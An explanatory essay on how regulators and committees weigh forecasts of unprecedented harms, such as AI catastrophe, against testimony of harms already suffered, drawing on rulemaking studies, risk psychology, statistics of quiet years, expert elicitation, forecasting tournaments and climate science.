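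Testimony from injured people doesn't seem to explain the committees' choices. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. The researchers found that industry and government were well represented across the states, while community groups and labour organisations appeared less often. Such a committee may neglect speculative catastrophes because its members are interested in adopting AI, even if it has heard from no victims.

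### What changes the outcome

The AI Action Plan does not mention copyright, although thousands of commenters raised it. It also omits federal privacy legislation and limits on high-risk uses, two of the most common requests from the 755 organisations whose comments IAPP examined. The plan did endorse more reliability testing and research into how AI systems work, so that people can control them better. But it also gave top priority to opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had raised. The administration was therefore probably following its own agenda, and the plan is weak evidence that it favoured forecasters over artists. The administration was also not obliged to reply to the comments, because it had only issued a request for information.

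Notice and comment, where agencies do owe replies, is a better test. Cuéllar (2004), in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, examined a rule that the US Treasury wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to give investigators easier access to bank records. He scored the 172 comments for sophistication using five features:

- whether the comment distinguished the regulation from the statute behind it
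- whether it showed an understanding of what the statute required
- whether it proposed an explicit change to the regulation
- whether it gave at least one example or argument for its concern
- how many pages long it was

A comment's score was the number of "yes" answers to the first four questions, multiplied by its length in pages. Suppose the parent of an injured child sends an agency one page describing the accident. The page contains an example but no legal analysis or proposed wording, so it scores 1. A manufacturer's eight-page letter with all four qualities scores 32, even if the parent is right and the manufacturer is wrong.

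More than 70% of the comments on the bank records rule came from members of the public worried about privacy. The Treasury did not mention privacy when it explained its final rule. It did make changes that financial firms had requested, such as limiting how far back they had to search their records. Cuéllar counted a comment as having "impact" if it mentioned a change that the agency later made, so some firms may have got credit for changes the Treasury would have made anyway. The Treasury's neglect of privacy is harder to attribute to this method of counting. No organised privacy group had commented to make the case more expertly.

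The published article, Cuéllar's *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2005), also examines rules on nuclear regulation and campaign finance. It finds that agencies accepted more suggestions from sophisticated comments, even after allowing for who sent them. Members of the public nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, but they usually had not turned those concerns into proposals the agency could adopt.

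The people who objected to the bank records rule mostly feared what the government would do with their financial information, a harm that had not yet happened. The Treasury ignored them as thoroughly as an agency might ignore a one-page account of an injury. A comment's influence seems to depend on whether it reads like the work of a specialist, which has little to do with whether the harm has happened. A forecaster who supplies a model, citations and draft wording meets Cuéllar's criteria more easily than most injured people could.

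Courts give agencies a reason to behave this way. Holm and Goodwin argue that judges generally fault agencies for failing to answer technical arguments or arguments about competing interests, and seldom for overlooking what a community has lived through. So an agency lawyer who is short of time will answer the comments most likely to come up in court. Holm and Goodwin work for an advocacy group that wants broader public participation, but the incentive they describe is plausible and fits Cuéllar's results.

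Expertise costs money, which can give wealthier organisations an advantage in public comments. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and agencies were more likely to repeat language from their comments in the introductions to final rules. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Legal and technical sophistication accounted for a large share of the link between wealth and success, but campaign donations did not.

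An agency can repeat a commenter's language while rejecting the request, so these results are better evidence of attention than of influence. Carpenter and colleagues also report mixed findings from earlier research. One study of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, found no relationship between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes. A 2006 study by Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee found that business comments on transport and labour rules predicted changes better than other comments did.

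When comments do lead to changes, the changes are often small. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

Mass campaigns have some influence, though it is harder to measure. Judge-Lord cites research by Steven Balla and colleagues, which found that agencies cited form letters less often than comments by lawyers and other professionals, and that form letters were less strongly associated with changes to rules. By contrast, Halpern (2014), in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, describes a study in which a financial regulator's final rules reflected organised public comments. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*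 found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups mobilised the public, and that coalitions that did so were more successful. Groups may choose to campaign on rules they already expect to win, so the campaigns may not fully explain that success.

Most comments on a rule can therefore describe individual experience and still have less influence than a few long letters from well-funded organisations. That is a serious objection to how agencies use comments, but it isn't evidence that they favour harms already suffered.

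### Why rare harms get less attention

Agencies mostly write rules on subjects that legislators have chosen, and legislators respond to voters. Any preference for harms already suffered may come from how people learn about danger, long before an agency asks for comments.

In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people choices between simple gambles. In one, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. Among people who read these odds, 36% took the gamble. Others saw no odds and instead sampled each option as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. Of this group, 72% took the gamble.

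Psychologists call this difference the *description-experience gap*. Its largest cause is that people stop sampling too early. Participants in the 2004 study typically drew about 15 times in all, seven or eight per option. The probability of drawing from the gamble seven times without a loss is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, so about half of the people who sampled it seven times would have thought it carried no risk of loss. Dirk Wulff and colleagues later combined data from more than 6,000 participants and confirmed the gap, but found that its size varied with the kind of gamble.

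A danger like the forecaster's, with a 2% chance per decade, is even harder to learn about from experience, since 40 years would pass without a catastrophe about 92% of the time. In the experiment, people who had drawn the big loss could have warned those who had not, but a global catastrophe would hit everyone at once, so nobody could warn others from experience before it happened.

The same research gives a regulator less reason to expect a committee to dismiss the forecaster. A legislator who hears "2%" is like the people who read the odds, who tend to give rare events more weight than people who learn by sampling do. The gap can explain why few members of the public raise an unprecedented harm unprompted, but it doesn't show that people will ignore one when somebody tells them about it.

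Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind the 2004 study, argued in 2006 that worry leads people to take precautions, and that statistical descriptions of global warming cause little worry because the harm seems abstract and distant. Someone can therefore accept a forecast as accurate and still feel no urge to act on it.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *availability heuristic*. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood and fell back to its earlier level within a decade, though the chance of a flood had hardly changed. Communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations as those that had saw about a third of the increase. This suggests that other people's testimony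 can partly substitute for experience, but there is no such testimony or news coverage for a harm that has never happened.

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to do more for one known person than for a statistic. It seems to favour the injured child at a hearing over the unnamed people who might die in a catastrophe, but the evidence for it has weakened. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 when they read about a hungry girl named Rokia and $1.14 when they read figures about millions of hungry people. But a 2016 review that combined 41 studies found only a very small average effect, and a larger repeat of the Rokia experiment, published in 2023, found none. A regulator should therefore be cautious about blaming its neglect of future victims on their lack of names and faces.

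Evidence from elections is more directly relevant. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American county election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A family knows when it receives a relief cheque, but may never find out that a drainage project kept its basement dry. Politicians who want votes therefore have a reason to delay spending until after a disaster. Many voters have lived through storms and floods, so the incentive to prepare for something unprecedented is probably weaker still.

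### When people worry too much

Some unlikely dangers attract too much attention. In studies that Paul Slovic reviewed in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first among 30 risky activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings largely followed the number of deaths per year. The public gave more weight to *dread*, Slovic's term for a group of qualities that includes lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. Some of this difference reflects values, since a person may reasonably consider one accident that kills 10,000 people worse than 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

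Strong feelings can also lead people to give little weight to probability, which is harder to defend. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. A committee that reacted to an imagined catastrophe as people did to the shock might treat a 0.01% chance much like a 1% chance, though the second gives it a hundred times as much reason to act.

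These tendencies don't amount to a general preference for past harms, because people neglect a rare danger when it is abstract but exaggerate it when they can easily picture it. A forecast of a reactor explosion therefore has an advantage over a forecast of a slow loss of control over computer systems, even if the loss of control is more probable.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

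People who work on existing harms sometimes make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people who need help now. Weber gave a reason to take this seriously in a 2006 article, where she suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger leaves less for others. She cited farmers in Argentina, whose worry about politics fell when their worry about the climate rose, although the political situation had not improved. But Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about climate change, even though they paid less attention to it.

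Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

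This is good evidence against the idea that hearing a forecast makes people care less about those already suffering, but it doesn't settle what happens in a legislature or an agency. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. Two issues can compete for staff and money even if everyone involved cares about both.

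Many people say they fear an AI catastrophe when pollsters ask about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. In a YouGov poll from June 2025, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Far fewer people choose AI when asked which danger is most likely to cause human extinction. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 4% of American adults chose AI, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war.

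How a regulator words a question affects how much support a forecast appears to have. If it asks people what worries them most, few will probably mention AI catastrophe, but if it asks whether they worry about AI catastrophe at all, many will say they do.

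## How much can be known about a harm that has never happened?

A committee member might reply to the forecaster that the industry's technology has been on sale for five years and has never caused mass casualties. That record is evidence of safety, and the committee can calculate how strong the evidence is.

### What quiet years can exclude

Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe in any one year. Suppose for now that *p* stays the same and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of a quiet year is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would give the observed record a chance of less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest annual risk that they cannot reject:

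*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five years, this is about 45%. A technology with a 40% chance of catastrophe every year would still have about an 8% chance of causing none in five years, so the committee can't exclude even a risk that high. For long records, the formula is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Quiet years | Largest annual risk not excluded | Shortcut (3/*n*) |
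|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years after 1945. That record is compatible with an annual risk of 3%, which would make a nuclear attack more likely than not within 23 years. The committee would need nearly 1,500 years without an attack to rule out the forecaster's estimate of 2% per decade, or about 0.2% a year.

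The formula rules out some risks but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is more likely. For that, the committee can use Bayes' theorem, which compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. Five years without a catastrophe had a 99.5% chance of happening if the annual risk is 0.1% and a 59% chance if it is 10%, so they favour the lower figure by only about 1.7 to 1. A member who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 63% probability, and a member who thought the higher one nine times as likely should still think it about five times as likely. Smaller differences are even harder to detect. A century without a catastrophe would favour 0.1% over 1% by about 2.5 to 1.

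This assumes a constant risk, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for a technology that changes every year. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.1% and doubles each year as the products become more powerful and more people use them. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is still 97%, so a quiet record does little to distinguish this case from a constant risk of 0.1%. But the chance of a catastrophe in the following three years is 21%. The risk could also fall as manufacturers learn from small accidents, in which case the early years would make the technology look more dangerous than it has become. And if the quiet years depended on precautions, the record doesn't show what would happen without those precautions.

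### Are survivors a biased sample?

The geological record of natural hazards goes back hundreds of millions of years, but nobody could find evidence in it of a catastrophe that wiped out their own ancestors. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Half of all periods are quiet, and another 5% contain an eruption that life survives. Survivors looking back will therefore find an eruption in about one period in 11, although the true rate is one in two, or 5.5 times as high.

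Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation starts from the true rate, which the survivors don't know and have to infer from the record. Suppose they find one eruption in 11 periods. That record is about 72 times as probable if the rate is one in 11 as it is if the rate is one in two. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels out. If eruptions were frequent, the few survivors would have a misleadingly calm record, but surviving that long would be so improbable that a calm record is still evidence of a low rate.

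Thomas's argument seems right, though some philosophers dispute its premise about how people should reason from their own existence. If it is right, the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived are good evidence about natural hazards. Thomas cites an estimate that this record favours an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over one of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. The record is not evidence that a five-year-old technology is safe. Even if Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow would not affect the committee's forecast much, because a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would leave billions alive to observe it.

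### Near misses

A more ordinary mistake is to count a near miss as a success. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. They argue that the successful launches contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

The accident happened because a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets failed in cold weather. Hot gas had damaged such seals on several earlier shuttle flights, but each shuttle had come home, and managers came to accept the damage. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather, and managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found seal damage on all four flights with the coldest joints, compared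 with three of the other 20. Anyone who looked only at the damaged flights would have missed this pattern, because the undamaged ones had nearly all been warm.

Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. By the formula above, the 24 successful flights ruled out only risks above 12%, so they could not support the managers' figure. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

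Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments published in 2008 that people who learned of earlier near misses tended to choose riskier options than people who didn't. That choice isn't always a mistake, because a near miss is some evidence that a backup system works if the system stopped the accident as designed. If only luck prevented the accident, such as the direction of the wind, the near miss shows only that the first fault can occur. Regulators can count near misses of both kinds.

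### Estimating the whole from its parts

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. An unprecedented harm has no base rate, but the faults that would lead to it may have one. Engineers combine these rates in a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several faults must all occur, and roughly add them when any one fault is enough.

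Suppose a chemical plant will poison its neighbours only if a valve, an alarm and the sprinklers all fail. The valve fails once in 100 years, the alarm one time in 50 and the sprinklers one time in 20. Multiplying these figures gives one disaster in 100,000 years, even though the plant has never had one. But the multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If the alarm and sprinklers both need electricity, and there is also a one in 200 chance that the power is out when the valve fails, the risk becomes about six times as high.

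The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of this kind in 1975, before any large commercial reactor had melted down. It estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Since then, the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The study probably underestimated the risk, though the comparison is rough because it covered two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. The study was better at finding weak points. It drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which both played a part at Three Mile Island in 1979.

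Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why very small estimates deserve particular suspicion. The chance of a disaster is the sum of two possibilities. Either the argument for safety is sound and the disaster happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the disaster happens:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

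Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying a city. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance that the experiment would destroy the city in that case, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million. That is 1,000 times the risk they calculated, so it makes up almost all of the overall risk.

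This does not make every remote danger serious. Someone still has to judge how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument failed, and for many fanciful disasters the danger would still be very small. The same reasoning applies to alarming estimates. If an argument for a 20% risk may be flawed, the estimate should move towards what a sensible person would have believed without it, which may be much lower.

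### Reasoning by analogy

Nobody has reliable failure rates for most of the steps by which a new technology might cause a catastrophe, so forecasters often look for similar events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done this, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often each occurs.

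How likely an unprecedented harm seems can depend on what it is compared with. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider the comparisons people have proposed for human extinction caused by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. They argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. By contrast, they say, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, because the same physics governs both.

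### Combining expert judgments

When neither parts nor analogies settle the matter, a regulator can ask specialists. *Expert elicitation* is a structured method for obtaining and combining their probability judgments. The best-known version is the "classical model" of the mathematician Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test:

1. Each expert answers the questions that matter and also ten or more *seed questions*, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a median, a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
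2. The analysts count where the true answers fall. If the expert's ranges are accurate, about 5% should fall below the low figure, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the high figure, and 5% above that. The *calibration score* is the probability that someone with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The analysts also calculate an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.
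4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a minimum.
5. They use these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall exactly as they should, with one below her low figure, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above her high figure. Her calibration score is 1. The second expert is overconfident, and five answers fall in each of the four intervals. His score is about 0.0001. Even if his narrower ranges give him three times her information score, his opinion will get almost no weight.

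Scientists have used this method since the 1990s to advise on the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat. Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies in 2017 and found that in most of them, weighting experts by their performance on some of the seed questions gave better answers to the remaining seed questions than weighting them equally did. This tested the weights only on seed questions. A volcanologist who can predict next month's tremors probably knows something about eruptions, but it is much harder to write seed questions that would show who understands a catastrophe unlike anything in the past.

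### A panel of 272 AI experts

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

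On average, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 AI risks if companies and governments did nothing further to address them. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming that companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the experts still put the chance above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24.

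These are much higher than the committee's 2%, but they cover a broader range of harms. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, for instance to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the financial test. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for disasters that would kill around 800 million people by 2030.

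The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Some had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited through the two recruitment routes that the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and someone who has spent years studying a danger is more likely than most to think it serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and they also acknowledge that the experts had no track record as forecasters. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which makes an average hard to interpret because it may match nobody's view. For example, if four people say 1% and a fifth says 60%, the average is about 13%.

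The study is therefore good evidence that many specialists consider severe harm a real possibility, but weak evidence about how probable it is. The 18 probabilities can't be added together, because one event could belong under several headings.

### Imagining what is not on the list

A panel can rate only the dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) blame this partly on the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to expect only the kinds of disaster that have already happened. It is named after the Roman poet who wrote that people assume the largest river they have seen is the largest there is.

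They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate each story's probability and cost. Decision-makers would then summarise the results, and the teams would repeat the process to identify more dangers that nobody had imagined. Keeping the teams separate matters because a writer who has spent a month on a frightening story is a poor judge of how likely it is.

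Carpenter and colleagues find a precedent in the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in central Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The instructions specify the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the wind direction. The precedent supports only half of the proposal, since the insurers estimate their losses but not how likely the bomb is. Carpenter and colleagues also rely on a mathematical model rather than a trial, so we don't yet know how well underwriters could put probabilities on the stories. Even without probabilities, a detailed story can help a regulator notice, for example, that two hospitals depend on the same power line.

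### Forecasting tournaments

Another way to decide whom to believe is to check people's past predictions against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting methods, describes a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournament identified people who consistently predicted events much better than others, and the best of them became known as *superforecasters*. They mostly predicted geopolitical events a few months or a year ahead.

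The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied this approach to threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and experts on those threats from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade each other and could win money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

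Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first to have known answers. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. One unexpectedly good generation of models would raise scores on all four tests, so these were not four separate mistakes.

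Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

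More recent AI forecasts have also been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 leading forecasters still saw only a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution that year.

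Forecasters may not have underestimated the danger by as much as they underestimated the technology. Faster progress may bring forward the date when an AI system could help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't show whether anyone will try to make one or succeed. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now, so large advances in ability need not have large effects straight away.

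### Are the numbers just feelings?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so only judgment remains, and they describe the resulting estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They thought the explanations from participants in the 2022 tournament were much like anyone else's speculation.

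A good track record would not solve the problem, they argue, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does the same except that he never goes below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance, so he exaggerates some dangers 10,000-fold. Telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another, because so few questions have true probabilities below 1% and the penalty on each is so small.

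Defenders of forecasting reply, much as Knight's critics do, that anyone who takes a position on AI policy relies on some estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about something that has never happened. A number at least lets others see how far two forecasters disagree and whether new evidence has changed their minds. "Very unlikely" could mean 5% to one committee member and one in a million to another.

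A second reply, which Casper and colleagues argue for, is that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect unprecedented harms in particular, because evidence of those harms comes last. They favour rules that would produce more evidence, such as requiring developers to disclose information. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act, and recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Much of this dispute is therefore about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, which more accurate probabilities would not settle.

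Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that a single figure for extinction by 2100 is worth little. When informed people's estimates range from almost zero to 12%, and months of argument don't bring them together, the average is a poor guide to the truth. Their case is weaker against forecasts of smaller and nearer harms. A committee that hears a 2% forecast of mass casualties can ask the forecaster to break it into steps. Experiments can test some steps today, such as whether a product gives useful help to someone with no laboratory training. For others, such as how many people would want to cause such harm, there is at least a partial record.

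### Does short-term skill transfer to catastrophes?

The case for trusting superforecasters about catastrophes depends on skill at ordinary questions carrying over to extraordinary ones. The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

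This doesn't prove that the skill fails to transfer. The participants were all fairly accurate, so it is hard to separate the best from the rest, and 38 questions are not many. But if short-term skill did carry over, the better forecasters should have tended to agree about the long-term risks, and they showed little sign of it. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Those answers will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, but not who is right about extinction.

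AI systems now do about as well as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. Regulators once needed several weeks and thousands of dollars to get a forecast from superforecasters, and may soon be able to get hundreds of AI forecasts in an afternoon. But according to Alexander, AI systems have been weaker at the conditional questions regulators most need answered, such as how the chance of an accident would change if a particular rule took effect. They have also underestimated progress in AI, as the human forecasters did.

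Forecasting skill probably transfers better when the new question resembles the old ones. Someone who has correctly predicted the results of several AI tests deserves some trust about when AI will be able to design a dangerous virus. That record has little bearing on whether anyone would release the virus or how many people it would kill, because those are questions about criminals and hospitals.

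## How did climate regulation come to rest on predicted harm?

Climate change is the largest case so far in which governments have written binding rules because of a forecast. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. In 1979 a panel of American scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney put the figure between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Hardly anyone could have testified to the harm then, because the warming was still difficult to distinguish from natural variation. The United States first limited greenhouse gases from cars in 2010 and repealed the limits in 2026.

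### How climate scientists express doubt

The IPCC rates the certainty of its findings on two scales. *Confidence*, which runs from very low to very high, reflects how good the evidence is and how much studies agree. *Likelihood* is a probability, which the IPCC gives only when it can quantify a finding.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
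| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A committee that hears only "2%" can't tell whether the number comes from a hundred experiments or a hunch. Scientists can make this clear by rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales. In 2021 the IPCC projected that the sea would likely rise by 63 to 101 cm by 2100 if emissions were very high. It also could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres, but it gave that higher figure low confidence because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets break up.

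The fixed terms also let readers track changes in the IPCC's judgment. In 2001 the IPCC thought it likely that people had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. By 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal.

Many readers misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms, though. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that volunteers took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, even with the IPCC's definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error.

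### Did the early projections come true?

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten of the projections agreed with the measurements.

A projection of this kind combines a guess about how much people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for wrong guesses about emissions, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming. The best-known miss is NASA scientist James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which overestimated later warming by about half. Hansen assumed more methane than people emitted, and more of the industrial gases that governments were just starting to phase out to protect the ozone layer. His physics was nearly right, and regulators mostly need the physics because they want to know what will happen if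 emissions rise or fall by a given amount.

Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by the oil company Exxon's scientists had also been accurate. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found in 2025 that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of sea-level rise, about 8 cm in 30 years, came close to the 9 cm that followed. But the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so other errors must have partly offset that one. Some of the newest climate models also simulate warming that is too fast, and in 2021 the IPCC used the measured warming to correct for them.

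### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999, 19 organisations petitioned EPA, the federal environmental agency, to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003. Massachusetts and other states sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs an injury of its own, and Massachusetts cited damage to its coastline. Sea level had risen by 10 to 20 cm during the twentieth century, and five of the nine justices accepted that the sea had "already begun to swallow" the state's land. They then relied on a state official's prediction that Massachusetts would lose much more. The loss already under way allowed the state to argue in court about the far larger loss that was predicted.

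Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, called the claim of land already lost "pure conjecture". He pointed out that the model Massachusetts used to map future flooding misjudged the height of the land by about 30 cm on average, a large error when the predicted rise is measured in tens of centimetres. The state had submitted very little evidence about particular acres. If one justice in the majority had agreed with Roberts, the court would not have considered the forecast, however good it was.

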